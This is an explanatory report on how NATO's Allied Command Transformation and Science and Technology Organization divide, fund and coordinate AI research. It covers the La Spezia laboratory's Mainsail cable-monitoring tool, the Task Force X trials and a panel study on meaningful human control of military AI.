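# How NATO's Allied Command Transformation and Science and Technology Organization share AI research

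## What the two organisations are and how they divide the work

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Two of its bodies share research on artificial intelligence (AI). Allied Command Transformation (ACT), a military headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, works out what forces, concepts and equipment the alliance will need in future wars. The Science and Technology Organization (STO) carries out and coordinates defence research for NATO and its members. Neither body commands the other. Research passes from the STO to ACT mainly through a maritime laboratory in La Spezia, Italy, which sells work to ACT; panels of experts whom the member nations send and pay; and long-range reports on technology trends.

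### Allied Command Transformation

NATO has two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations, under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), plans and carries out all of the alliance's military operations. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) prepares forces for future operations. ACT's *Welcome to Allied Command Transformation* lists four functions: strategic thinking, capability development, education and training (with exercises), and cooperation with outside partners. ACT's staff write concepts, which describe new ways to deal with a military problem. They contribute to the NATO Defence Planning Process, which turns political guidance into commitments by each member to provide particular forces and equipment. They also sponsor around 20 experiments a year.

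This split by function is fairly recent. From 1952, NATO's Allied Command Atlantic was responsible for guarding the sea lanes between North America and Europe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO's leaders agreed on a leaner structure at their 2002 Prague summit, and ACT replaced the Atlantic command on 19 June 2003.

The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT) leads ACT. Admiral Pierre Vandier held the post in November 2026 (NATO, 2026). SACT answers to the Military Committee, where the members' most senior officers sit. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, ranks above that committee.

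### The reform of 2010 to 2012

ACT once had its own research laboratory. In a pre-reform organisation chart, NATO Allied Command Transformation placed the Undersea Research Centre in La Spezia under the Norfolk headquarters, in the same row as training centres in Poland and Norway. A separate body, the Research and Technology Organization, managed the nations' joint research.

NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023) traces the STO to the 2010 Lisbon summit, where the allies decided to reform NATO's many agencies. That decision led to a merger of the two research bodies. The new organisation began on 1 July 2012 under a Charter that the Council had approved (C-M(2012)0046). The laboratory was renamed the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), and ACT, which had commanded it, became its customer.

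### How the Science and Technology Organization works

Under the Charter, the Science and Technology Board (STB) governs the STO. According to NATO STO's *STO at a Glance* (2022), the Board's members come from the allied nations and typically run their countries' defence research budgets and programmes. Only these national members can make decisions, though other NATO bodies with an interest in research also send representatives. ACT is one of these bodies, so it can argue for a topic on the Board but cannot approve it.

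The Board reports to the Council through two committees, which NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* identifies as the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors, a group of the officials who buy weapons for the member states. The Military Committee is therefore above both ACT and the STO. ACT reports directly to it, while the STO also has its own board of national officials and a second committee to report to. Legally, ACT is part of NATO's command structure, while the STO, as DIRS's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)* explains to Belgian researchers, is a subsidiary body with the same legal status as NATO itself.

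The NATO Chief Scientist leads the STO as chair of the Board, head of the Office of the Chief Scientist, and senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership. The Council appointed Steen Søndergaard to the post on 1 July 2025. He had directed Denmark's defence research centre since 2016 (*Mr Steen Søndergaard*, official NATO biography, 2025).

Three executive bodies do the daily work:

- The Office of the Chief Scientist, at NATO headquarters in Brussels, prepares scientific advice for political and military leaders. It is tiny, with nine people in post at the end of 2024.
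- The Collaboration Support Office, at Neuilly-sur-Seine near Paris, supports the research that nations do together. It had a staff of 50.
- CMRE, in La Spezia, employs its own scientists and engineers and works with two research ships.

Each office has its own head, and none controls the others. The Chief Scientist oversees the offices in France and Italy through the Board, chairing it and, according to DIRS, making sure from day to day that the offices carry out its decisions.

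The largest part of the STO is the Collaborative Programme of Work, the yearly set of research activities that nations carry out together. In 2022 it involved about 300 projects a year and more than 5,000 national experts, who are not on the STO's payroll. Seven committees manage the programme. Six are panels, on vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, analysis, systems integration, and sensors; the seventh is a group for modelling and simulation. In its highlights for 2024, the STO reported the creation of another committee, for Technology and Science Incubation, which was to begin work in 2025.

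The Charter also requires the Board, as part of "unified governance", to write, carry out and update a long-term science and technology strategy for the whole of NATO. NATO (2018) explained in an earlier edition of that strategy that the Board *directly* governs the STO and provides unified governance for all other NATO research, which in practice has meant setting priorities, inviting yearly progress reports and encouraging the various programmes to fit together. ACT's experiments fall under this looser authority. None of the Charter provisions that NATO cites in its strategies and accounts gives ACT a share in governing the STO; they concern the Board, the Chief Scientist, the three executive bodies and their finances.

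### Two ways of paying

The accounts for 2024, published with NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), show two quite different kinds of money inside one organisation. (IBAN is the International Board of Auditors for NATO, which approved the accounts without reservation.)

Common funding, which all NATO members pay into a shared budget, supports the offices in Brussels and Neuilly. The nations screen the proposed budgets, and NATO's Budget Committee approves them and reviews the spending twice a year. Lapsed appropriations go back to the members.

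CMRE is customer-funded, which means it earns its income by selling its work. It asks customers to pay in advance or at agreed milestones, and a finance group under the Board examines its yearly plan and the rates it charges. CMRE keeps any surplus in reserve for ship maintenance, investment and bad years.

| STO body | Source of money | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Chief Scientist | Common funding | €6.9 million |
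| Collaboration Support Office | Common funding | €10.0 million |
| CMRE | Customers | €36.5 million |

The STO's total revenue was €48.9 million, about €4.4 million less than the combined revenue of its three parts, because the total leaves out services that one part sold to another. CMRE must have been the seller, since it is the only part that sells services. Total expenses were €45.2 million, up from €38.5 million in 2023. The revenue of the two common-funded offices also grew in a year, by almost two fifths at the Chief Scientist's office and by a quarter at the Collaboration Support Office.

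These sums leave out most of what the research costs. National employers pay the experts on the panels, and their salaries don't appear in NATO's accounts. In a leaflet from about 2019, NATO STO estimated that the nations spent €500 million a year on the collaborative programme, compared with €6.6 million from NATO's budget to support it. The estimate is rough and now old, but even if it were several times too high, national spending would still far exceed NATO's.

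Funding largely determines how much ACT can ask for. CMRE plans its programme with its paying customers, and ACT, as the largest, can get a particular AI project onto the laboratory's schedule by ordering it. The panels rely on people whom the nations lend and who work on national priorities, so ACT has to persuade them to take on the work it wants.

### Who does what, and where the work overlaps

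NATO's 2018 strategy described its research community as made up of users, who define requirements and use the results, and providers, who fulfil those requirements. The STO is mostly a provider and ACT mostly a user. The current *Science & Technology Strategy* (NATO, 2025) keeps that division. The STO conducts research, gives senior decision-makers evidence-based advice and acts as the "focal point of coordination" for all research in NATO. ACT defines the capabilities the alliance's forces need and promotes military adoption of new technology.

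Suppose a program trained on sonar recordings could identify submarines. STO scientists would develop the method, measure its error rate and publish the results. ACT would establish what naval commanders need from such a tool, test it in an exercise, and write the concept for its use and the requirement that a later purchase must meet. The same sequence would apply to AI for planning or for sorting intelligence reports. NATO's strategy does not set up a separate arrangement for AI or assign it to a single body.

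In practice the division is less clear, because both organisations do foresight work and both run trials. NATO's 2018 strategy lists the STO's "Technology Watch and Horizon Scanning" and ACT's "Foresight Analysis" as two examples of the same activity. It also includes ACT's programme of concept development and experimentation among NATO's research programmes, alongside those of the panels and CMRE. The STO also builds prototypes and demonstrates technology. The two organisations overlap in modelling and simulation as well, which has its own group among the STO's committees and which ACT combines with AI to test options and train staff.

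Some of this duplication is hard to avoid, because scientists testing whether a system works and officers judging whether it is useful will often need the same prototype in the same exercise. They can share an exercise, as in October 2024, when CMRE led experiments with autonomous systems at an ACT event.

The overlap in coordination is more awkward. The STO is the focal point for all research, but the 2025 strategy also makes SACT the lead strategic command for science and technology, with SACEUR in support, and gives SACT responsibility for aligning military requirements and research priorities. Neither mandate overrides the other, so if ACT wanted more work on, for example, the reliability of AI in targeting and the Board preferred other subjects, SACT could not order the change. The dispute would presumably go to the nations, which sit on both the Board and the Military Committee.

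### The Structured Partnership

In June 2022 General Philippe Lavigne, then SACT, spoke to the STO's scientists at a symposium in Paris. ACT's report of the speech, *General Lavigne Addresses NATO Scientific Community* (2022), refers to a "Structured Partnership" between ACT and the STO and gives it two priorities, both of which come from ACT. The first is the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, a 20-year vision of how the alliance's forces should adapt. Its goals include "cognitive superiority", which means understanding both the adversary and one's own side better than the adversary does, and command across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace with a near-instant picture of events. The second is the Warfare Development Agenda, the plan for putting the concept into effect.

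AI research is relevant to both goals because they depend on making sense of large amounts of data quickly. But ACT's report sets out no terms for the partnership, such as a joint committee, a budget or a rule for choosing projects, so it reads more like an agreement about direction than a contract.

NATO's 2025 strategy and the STO's accounts for 2024 make it likely that the partnership continues in some form, but they do not establish that the priorities of 2022 still guide it. The strategy, which is the stronger evidence, makes SACT responsible for maintaining "structured partnerships", in the plural and without capitals, but does not name the partners. According to the accounts, the Chief Scientist's office intensified its coordination with ACT and several other bodies in 2024.

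### What the 2025 strategy changed

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the new strategy on 5 June 2025 to replace the 2018 one. The 2018 strategy's three goals were to speed up the development of capabilities, give timely advice and build partnerships. It placed coordination below these goals, as one of four areas for investment, under the heading "promote coherence".

NATO's 2025 strategy made coordination a goal in its own right, under the title "Orchestrate & Energise". NATO now wants its research bodies to share information without waiting for a request, bring researchers and soldiers into direct contact, test results by experiment and put them to use faster. The strategy's other two goals are to anticipate and invest, and to protect research from interference by rivals. NATO (2025) named AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as examples of critical areas that should receive more investment.

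NATO also broadened its research community. In 2018 it had divided the community into four areas of interest: armaments, military, command and control, and security. The new "S&T Enterprise" has eight communities, including innovation, intelligence and defence planning. ACT's role is also clearer. The older strategy mentioned ACT as the owner of an experimentation programme and some foresight work, while the new one sets out its duty to define requirements and SACT's lead among the commands.

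However, NATO did not put anyone in charge. The Enterprise is a federation of separately founded bodies, each with its own mandate. According to the strategy, fast adoption of technology needs money and synchronisation "at a level that does not exist in NATO at this time", but the strategy contains no budget or deadlines. The 2018 strategy required the Board to review progress every year and report to the Council, and the published 2025 text has no equivalent requirement. Under the new goal, ACT therefore has much the same means as before. It can buy research from the centre in La Spezia and try to interest the nations in the questions it wants answered.

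## The La Spezia laboratory and its work for ACT

NATO founded its laboratory in La Spezia in 1959 to study anti-submarine warfare for the Supreme Allied Commander Atlantic. According to CMRE's *Annual report 2025*, it was first called the SACLANT ASW Research Centre. ACT later commanded it until the 2012 reform.

The ships took longer to transfer. The laboratory has used the *Alliance*, an ice-capable research vessel, since 1988 and the coastal vessel *Leonardo* since 2002. SACT kept formal custody of both until 1 January 2016, when custody passed to CMRE under a North Atlantic Council decision of 21 December 2015. This changed little on board, because the laboratory had had full operational control of both ships since they entered service, as NATO notes in the STO's accounts for 2024. Italian Navy crews sail them under the Italian flag, and CMRE cannot sell or scrap either one without the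 Council's approval.

ACT's change from the laboratory's commander to its customer mattered more. ACT could once give the laboratory orders, but now it buys the laboratory's work at a price that covers overheads as well as scientists' time. CMRE can run at a loss, and its *Financial Overview* reports that higher revenues from 2022 to 2024 made up for earlier deficits. It can also sell to others, and its customers now include NATO's operational headquarters, Italian industry and a laboratory at Pennsylvania State University. Catherine Warner, then CMRE's director, said in Maritime Professional's *Dr. Catherine Warner, Director, NATO CMRE* (2019) that science seldom gets the largest share of military money, so "we have to show that we are relevant."

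### How ACT orders and pays for research

ACT sponsors a Maritime Science and Technology Programme of Work, which CMRE carries out through projects on subjects such as surveillance, uncrewed vehicles and the demonstration of new equipment. NATO publishes little about how ACT chooses these projects. CMRE presents them as parts of one sponsored programme, not as contracts it won against other laboratories, so the arrangement looks more like assigning work under an agreed plan than competitive bidding. Warner said that scientists also bring their own ideas to La Spezia.

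CMRE then calculates the price. It adds an indirect charge to direct costs to cover administration, ship maintenance and computing. The rate was 71.2% in both 2024 and 2025. If it applies to all direct costs, a project with €100,000 in direct costs would cost ACT €171,200. CMRE charges a separate daily rate for time on the *Alliance*. The Board's finance group examines these rates, which gives national officials influence over the price, while ACT decides what to buy.

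Much of ACT's money arrives only after CMRE has done the work. At the end of 2024, other NATO bodies owed the STO €2.6 million, mainly on invoices to ACT. The STO had not yet billed another €4.7 million of work it had done, mostly for ACT.

National representatives on the Maritime Science and Technology Committee, a smaller body under the Board, come to La Spezia twice a year to review and comment on the whole programme, including its results. Twelve nations took part in the May 2025 meeting, according to CMRE's *Notable Events*. The nations' role is advisory, but Warner called them "ultimately the customer", since ACT's money also comes from them.

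The STO's accounts for 2023 and 2024 show how fast this business has grown:

| CMRE | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from services | €29.3 million | €34.7 million | €36.4 million |
| Part sold to other STO offices | €0.1 million | €3.0 million | €4.4 million |
| Surplus | €4.0 million | €6.1 million | €3.7 million |

ACT's exact share of CMRE's revenue in any one year is not public. CMRE puts it at "more than 80%" without naming a year, and in 2019 Warner put it at about 75%. ACT's programme was worth about €25 million a year in 2022, which fits the higher figure. In 2024 CMRE sold 12% of its services inside the STO, so ACT cannot have bought more than 88%.

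CMRE's hiring has not kept up with its customers' orders. At the end of 2024 it had filled 142 of its 219 customer-funded posts, compared with 121 of 169 a year before. The gap comes more from expansion than from people leaving, since only five staff left in 2025. By the end of that year CMRE employed 155 civilians. NATO's auditors qualified their opinion on the STO's compliance with the rules in 2023 because CMRE had committed €3.4 million to its ship manager for maintenance and dry-docking without a competition or a waiver. The finance group granted a waiver for 2024 and 2025.

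### Mainsail and the watch over undersea cables

The best-documented AI product of this relationship is Mainsail, a program that monitors shipping near undersea cables and pipelines. The need became urgent on 26 September 2022, when explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. Researchers at CMRE and several universities were soon studying how to monitor such sites, in work partly funded by ACT and the Chief Scientist's office (*Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023)). Éric Pouliquen, CMRE's director, said in a NATO video (2025) that he believed the Nord Stream damage came from a detonation, while in later incidents cables broke when a ship dragged its anchor across them. A monitoring program therefore has to detect more than one form of sabotage.

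Mainsail therefore looks for unusual behaviour. It takes in satellite images, sonar and readings from underwater sensors, and its algorithms learn a "pattern of life", meaning the normal traffic in an area (NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail*, 2025). It can then flag a ship that seems to be leaving its course to damage a cable or gather intelligence about it (High North News' *Protecting Undersea Cables With Artificial Intelligence*). The operator gets an alert, sees the ship and nearby cables on a map, and can replay the ship's track.

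Much of the difficulty lies in combining the data. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but a crew can switch it off, and a satellite may pass only now and then. CMRE's *Maritime Seabed-to-Space Situational Awareness* names factor graphs as one of the methods that its ACT-funded project uses for this. A factor graph breaks one large probability problem into small terms that each involve only a few unknowns. In the simplest textbook case, with xₜ for a ship's position at time t and zₛ,ₜ for the report of sensor s at that time, the probability of a whole track is

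P(track | reports) ∝ ∏ₜ ( P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × ∏ₛ P(zₛ,ₜ | xₜ) )

The term P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) describes how ships move. For example, a tanker cannot travel ten miles in a minute. Each of the other terms describes how well one sensor's report fits a supposed position. If a ship stops broadcasting, the AIS term drops out, but the remaining sensors and the motion term still narrow down where the ship can be.

A second program, the Maritime Trajectory Classification tool, uses deep learning to separate suspicious tracks from ordinary ones. CMRE reports that recent work has improved this tool to reduce false alarms, but gives no rates. The rates matter because sabotage is so rare. If a system watched 500 ships a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, its operators would get five false alerts every day, compared with perhaps a few real incidents a year. CMRE is also trying to tell in real time, from sparse AIS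 reports, whether a ship may be dragging an anchor near a cable. Janes describes related work on sound, which CMRE began by studying the noise of an anchor dropping to the seabed.

In September 2025 CMRE first tested at sea a deep-learning method that detects and tracks ships by the noise they make. A single underwater microphone picked up the sound of passing ships, and a processor on the same platform estimated the distance to several of them at once, in real time (CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*). The method cannot triangulate with only one microphone, so it has to infer distance from the character of the sound. CMRE called the test a success but published no figures for range errors, missed ships or false detections, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works.

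There is better evidence that people use Mainsail. Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM), which directs NATO's naval forces from Northwood in England, has a centre for the security of undersea infrastructure whose staff use the program every day. MARCOM now pays for support, bug fixes and the work of turning the prototype into a finished product. Lieutenant Commander Grant Bentley, who serves at the centre, praised ACT's Innovation Branch for pairing users with CMRE's programmers and called the results of "just a few months of development" remarkable. That development drew on several years of AI research that ACT had already paid for.

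Mainsail is in regular use, but it is unclear whether it helps catch saboteurs, because neither CMRE nor ACT has reported how many alerts it has raised, how many were correct, or whether any led a navy to stop a ship.

### Vehicles that sense, classify and coordinate

CMRE's work on uncrewed vehicles grew partly out of mine hunting, which is slow and dangerous for crews. Usually, a vehicle surveys the seabed, the crew recovers it, and analysts go through its data. CMRE wanted the vehicle to do part of the analysis while still underwater.

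In 2019, Warner described how the vehicle searches for mines. It makes images with sound. One of the newer sensors is synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many points along the vehicle's path to get the sharpness of a much longer antenna. On board, a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise shapes in images, checks the images for mines. CMRE trained its networks on nearly 60 years of acoustic data about mine shapes. When a vehicle finds a likely target, it can signal another vehicle with a different sensor to inspect the object.

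CMRE tested this in an Italian mine-hunting exercise. Its vehicle MUSCLE, a modified commercial model, identified the types of vehicle the Italian Navy had deployed, worked out how to communicate with them, and then asked one to inspect an object. CMRE had not altered the Italian vehicles. The vehicles could cooperate partly because the laboratory had spent ten years developing JANUS, a common digital language for underwater communication that NATO adopted as a standard. Warner said "it worked", but did not give a detection rate or the number of objects the vehicles had examined.

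More recent trials have focused on connecting many machines. CMRE supplied the software that linked the vehicles and gave MARCOM's staff a single picture of the area for REPMUS, an exercise Portugal leads each year, and for the NATO exercise that followed it in September 2025. More than 200 vehicles and sensors connected to the software and exchanged several thousand messages a minute, according to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*. CMRE also flew a drone that detects and classifies floating mines with an on-board program. The message count measures load but does not show how often data arrived late or wrong, or whether the drone mistook other floating objects for mines.

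### Task Force X in the Baltic and the Arctic

The connecting software is the easiest part of CMRE's research to trace into an ACT operation. NATO launched Task Force X Baltic in January 2025 to protect undersea infrastructure with uncrewed systems alongside ordinary warships. ACT led it, and the sea trial from 9 to 27 June was the first use of ACT's Task Force X concept (Naval News' *NATO's Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response*).

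Eight allies took part, with more than 70 systems in the air, on the surface and under water. They included four Saildrone Voyagers, which are uncrewed surface vessels. *Unmanned Saildrones Track Russian 'Shadow Fleet' During NATO Baltic Sea Operations* (Schuler, 2025) reports that these vessels identified ships of Russia's "shadow fleet". CMRE largely worked on making the data compatible. It had helped to write a NATO standard for controlling uncrewed systems of different makes, and its software carried live data from the task force and the *Alliance* into CWIX, ACT's yearly test of whether allied systems can communicate. In the naval exercise that followed REPMUS, CMRE tested the version of the standard developed at CWIX, and every autonomous system in the area sent its position and contacts to NATO's command systems.

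NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X-Baltic* (2026) reports that the systems were available on average for 75% of an eight-hour day, or about six hours, and cost a third as much as comparable coverage with crewed frigates. The availability figure is respectable for a first trial but falls well short of round-the-clock surveillance, unless vehicles take turns. ACT does not explain how it calculated the cost, and the comparison covers only surveillance, whereas a frigate can also board a suspicious ship.

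In February 2026 eight allies, a slightly different group than before, signed a letter of intent to move to a second phase. They plan to replace the trial fleet with systems that nations own and NATO can task, while ACT connects the national efforts and supports shared data. Britain and the United States have given contracts to companies that took part in the trial, and Germany has bought uncrewed vessels for reconnaissance, underwater sensing and mine clearance. ACT lists these purchases as having followed the trial, which may have influenced them, but countries were already buying such systems, and they bought these from industry. CMRE's contribution will continue through the standard and the software if the nations keep using them.

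Task Force X Arctic began on 6 June 2026, when the *Alliance* left La Spezia for the High North (NATO, 2026). ACT leads the project and CMRE runs the technical work. *NATO’s Drone Network Faces Arctic Winter* (Teige, 2026) describes a design in which commanders set the objectives, the priorities and the risk they will accept. Software then assigns suitable sensors and vehicles, shares what they find and changes the assignments as conditions change, while commanders keep control.

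The team tested the system off Iceland in June and July and with a wider mix of equipment at REPMUS in September. At a press briefing on 10 November, its leaders said they were working on the "problem of integration" among 32 nations rather than developing new vehicles (Future Warfare Magazine's *NATO’s Task Force X-Arctic delineates upcoming tests & demonstrations*). They expected the next experiment, in Norway, to include twelve companies, drones and three types of uncrewed ground vehicle, one of them amphibious. Those trials were under way at the start of December, and NATO had published no performance results from them. Two smaller exercises should follow in the first half of 2027 and a final demonstration that summer. ACT says the findings will inform national purchases and future NATO standards.

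### The Innovation Continuum

ACT also pays CMRE to take part in the Innovation Continuum, a yearly series of four events (SPARK, IGNITE, GLOW and SHINE) that runs from spotting promising technologies to demonstrating them. Companies, universities and national laboratories take part, and more than 700 people came to SHINE at Istanbul Technical University in October 2025.

CMRE worked in three of the groups there. In one, its staff helped control uncrewed vessels of different makes and use their data, through the same NATO standard as in the Baltic. In another, they showed how a quantum magnetometer, a very sensitive detector of magnetic fields, can help precise navigation. The AI group watched a CMRE drone find, track and report drifting mines on its own. Mainsail had appeared at the same event a year earlier, and Bentley said that seeing it there showed how it could connect with other tools.

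These events let ACT show laboratory work to officers early and let CMRE hear what is wrong with it. They are limited as tests because ACT pays for the work, runs the event and announces the outcome, and ACT and CMRE afterwards publish mostly what worked.

### Relevance and the long view

CMRE gets more than four-fifths of its income from one military customer, so it has good reason to favour work that the customer can soon see in operation. Some evidence suggests that it does. Warner said in 2019 that she expected CMRE to do more prototypes and demonstrations, and its prominent AI results since then have been of that kind. The STO's highlights for 2024 report that the military commands requested more work, and describe the laboratory's mission as helping NATO's forces become more effective, "faster".

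CMRE's dependence on ACT is also a financial risk, because it has to pay for two ships and a large overhead whether or not ACT renews its orders. Its general reserve was €12.5 million at the end of 2024, enough for about four and a half months of spending.

The defenders of the model can point to Mainsail. Admiral Vandier saw the program in La Spezia in February 2025, and in *Foreword* he counts it among "precisely the kinds of scientific solutions" that NATO must deliver to its commands. Søndergaard, the Chief Scientist, similarly credits the laboratory in *Foreword* with keeping research close to real operational problems. Both men have an interest, Vandier as the main buyer and Søndergaard as head of the organisation that sells. MARCOM's decision to use Mainsail daily and help pay for it is stronger evidence, because an operational headquarters has little reason to spend money on a tool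 that does not help it.

So far, the record does not show that ACT's funding has displaced long-term research at CMRE. When ACT paid for about 75% of CMRE's work, Warner described most of that work as very early-stage basic research. JANUS took a decade, Mainsail drew on years of earlier studies, and ACT still pays for mathematical work on machine learning. But the quick successes of 2024 and 2025 depended on results from earlier years, and CMRE does not publish how it divides its spending between early research and demonstrations. If the share for early research is shrinking, the effect on what CMRE can offer ACT may not show for several years.

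## AI research in the STO's panels

ACT can order research from La Spezia, but it has to ask the panels, whose experts the member nations supply and pay.

### From proposal to publication

A proposal can come from a nation, a scientist in the network or a NATO body such as ACT, but at least four nations must support it. According to NATO STO's programme for 2024, the proposers write a Technical Activity Proposal, which the panel must accept unanimously at one of its two business meetings a year. An exploratory team can then start. A larger study goes on to the Science and Technology Board and begins if no member objects within two weeks.

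Each nation on the panel can veto a study because approval must be unanimous, though a nation that dislikes a study can instead send no experts. For ACT, the first step of finding four nations with suitable experts to spare is probably harder than getting approval.

Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, describe the main types of activity and how long they usually last:

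| Activity | Purpose | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory team | Finds out whether an idea justifies a larger study | One year |
| Research task group | Studies one problem in depth, sometimes with a field trial | Three years, or more if delayed |
| Research symposium | Presents papers to more than 100 people | Three to four days |
| Specialists' meeting | Lets specialists compare work on one topic | Two to three days |
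| Research workshop | Brings together a small, selected group | Two to three days |

The programme for 2024 opened with 343 activities on all subjects, including some that had finished their research and were awaiting publication.

### Which panels work on AI

AI turns up in almost every panel, since a radar engineer and a military doctor may both use it. Three panels matter most here.

The Information Systems Technology panel (IST) studies AI algorithms, their security and the networks they run on. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists 34 current and planned IST activities in *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, and 12 of them have AI or machine learning in their titles. The Human Factors and Medicine panel (HFM) studies the people who work with AI. The System Analysis and Studies panel (SAS) studies how a technology would affect military operations and decisions.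 Its SAS-158 group examined how AI could link sensors that belong to different armed services.

Other panels use AI as a tool. The STO's *2024 Highlights* include the sensors panel's study of AI in cognitive radar, which adjusts its signals in response to what it detects.

### The work of 2010 to 2021

The review by Granak and three colleagues in the Office of the Chief Scientist is the best single account of AI research by the panels and the La Spezia laboratory before chatbots became widespread. It groups more than a decade of work into seven themes: algorithms, command and communications, human-machine teams, intelligence and surveillance, maintenance and logistics, training and simulation, and unmanned vehicles.

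Intelligence and surveillance was the largest theme, filling 38 of the 109 pages of the annotated bibliography. Page counts are only a rough measure of volume because some entries are longer than others. Much of this work applied AI to another problem, such as recognising a target or deciding when to replace a fleet of vehicles.

Granak and colleagues also noted that NATO's command processes had no automatic way to check a source's credibility or to detect circular reporting, in which one report reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. They attributed AI's failure to grasp context to a shortage of military data that people had labelled correctly. They called for more research on robustness, including ways to protect a system from deliberate manipulation of its inputs. Several IST groups now work on defences against such manipulation.

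The review is weak evidence of influence because each entry gives the type of activity and its main conclusions but does not record whether a commander or a purchasing agency acted on the scientists' recommendations. Most of the underlying reports also require a login that the STO gives to people from allied and partner nations.

### A study in full: meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. Almost everyone in that debate wants such control, but few agree on what it is. The danger is control in name only, in which a person sits at the console to satisfy a policy, has neither the time nor the information to change anything, and takes the blame when the machine kills the wrong people.

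The HFM panel first set up an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, to clarify the term, and a task group, HFM-330, followed. Michael Boardman and David McNeish of Britain's defence research laboratory give the group's working definition in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Under this definition, humans have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later.

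This definition is demanding because it requires a person both to understand what the system is about to do and to be able to stop it in time.

The STO released the group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), on 14 January 2026. The group worked from military scenarios, including one with an armed ground robot in a tunnel. It classified control by whether it happens during the action or beforehand, whether one person or several exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. The group also distinguished between older planning and search programs, deep learning, and generative AI, because a person can inspect the rules of a route planner far more easily than the workings of a language model.

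Its central finding is that control depends on the whole arrangement of people, equipment, training and rules, not on any one feature of a machine, and that somebody has to maintain that control for as long as the system is in service. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes 17 methods the group proposed for doing so, ranging from technical design practices to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations.

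Boardman and McNeish give examples of what this means over a system's life. Before a weapon enters service, lawyers review it and engineers test it. During an operation, rules of engagement restrict its use and officers record who is responsible for its effects. Afterwards, investigators study failures and change the training.

The group connects its methods with a "holistic bowtie model", which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) had set out in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model places the human and the machine inside an organisation, the organisation inside a society, and the society inside the wider environment. This is useful for showing how parliaments and procurement offices also shape what a soldier can control, but less useful to an engineer deciding how long an alert should stay on a screen.

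The group recommends that designers involve a system's various stakeholders from the early stages and that researchers develop the 17 methods into practical solutions. It found no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's press release.

### Could anyone apply it to a real system?

The exploratory team broke human control down into six conditions, each of which can be met to varying degrees. The conditions are specific enough to try out on Mainsail, the program that watches for threats to undersea cables, and on an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles.

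| Condition | Mainsail operator | Officer in charge of the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice among possible actions | Can investigate an alert or dismiss it | May only be able to let the gun fire or stop it |
| Power to change the system's behaviour | Decides what follows from an alert | Can set limits in advance |
| Enough time | Usually minutes or more | Seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | Map of ships and cables, replay of tracks | Depends on the radar picture |
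| Understanding of the system | Needs to know why it flagged a ship | Needs to know what it treats as a target |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Needs error rates for those waters | Needs realistic test results |

Mainsail does well on the first four. The last two depend on facts its makers have not published, especially how often it is wrong. The exercise at least shows a buyer what to ask for.

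Real control is harder with the gun because the officer has so little time. If the ship detects missiles nine kilometres away and they fly at 300 metres a second, the officer has 30 seconds. If each missile takes 10 seconds to check, the officer has time for only three. A fourth makes real control impossible, however good the display is.

Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision may not be feasible in some cases, such as point defence. Control then has to come earlier, through limits on where, when and against what the system may act, and through conditions that make it stop. The definition still applies, but the test becomes whether the officer who set the limits beforehand foresaw, for example, that a friendly helicopter might fly through the area.

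The six conditions do not specify how well an operator must be able to predict a system's behaviour, for example, before control counts as meaningful. In its summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper, NATO STO calls for researchers to develop robust measures of human control, which suggests that they did not yet have them.

The published evidence of use is also limited. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) applied some related methods to a search-and-rescue task to envision how a team of soldiers and robots might work. This supports the methods as design aids, but it does not show whether a navy's operators have control of a weapon in combat.

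A navy could collect some of the missing evidence in an exercise. It might give Mainsail's operators 40 alerts, 20 of them false, and count how many they reject before anyone sends a ship. ACT would be a natural choice to organise this. For now, the six conditions would be a useful checklist for a design review or a purchase, but meeting them would be weak evidence that a finished system is safe to use.

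### NATO's principles of responsible use

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all military AI, including systems that are not weapons, such as logistics software.

HFM-330 discusses the principles in its report, and half of them closely match its idea of control. Governability means, among other things, that people can notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off, which requires time and the power to intervene. Explainability helps the operator understand the system. Accountability makes little sense unless the accountable person had a real choice.

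Human control does not guarantee the other three, which are reliability, freedom from bias and lawfulness. An officer can have complete control over a program that recognises tanks badly, or that performs worse in snow because its makers trained it on pictures of deserts. The officer may catch some of the resulting errors, but reliability and bias must be tested separately, and a lawyer must assess lawfulness.

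The principles also leave open who sets the threshold when allies share a system. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, points out that two allies may operate the same chain of sensors and weapons but have different national rules on when it may kill. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service. Software could then compare the thresholds, but the allies would still have to agree on which one prevails, and they cannot settle that using HFM-330's definition.

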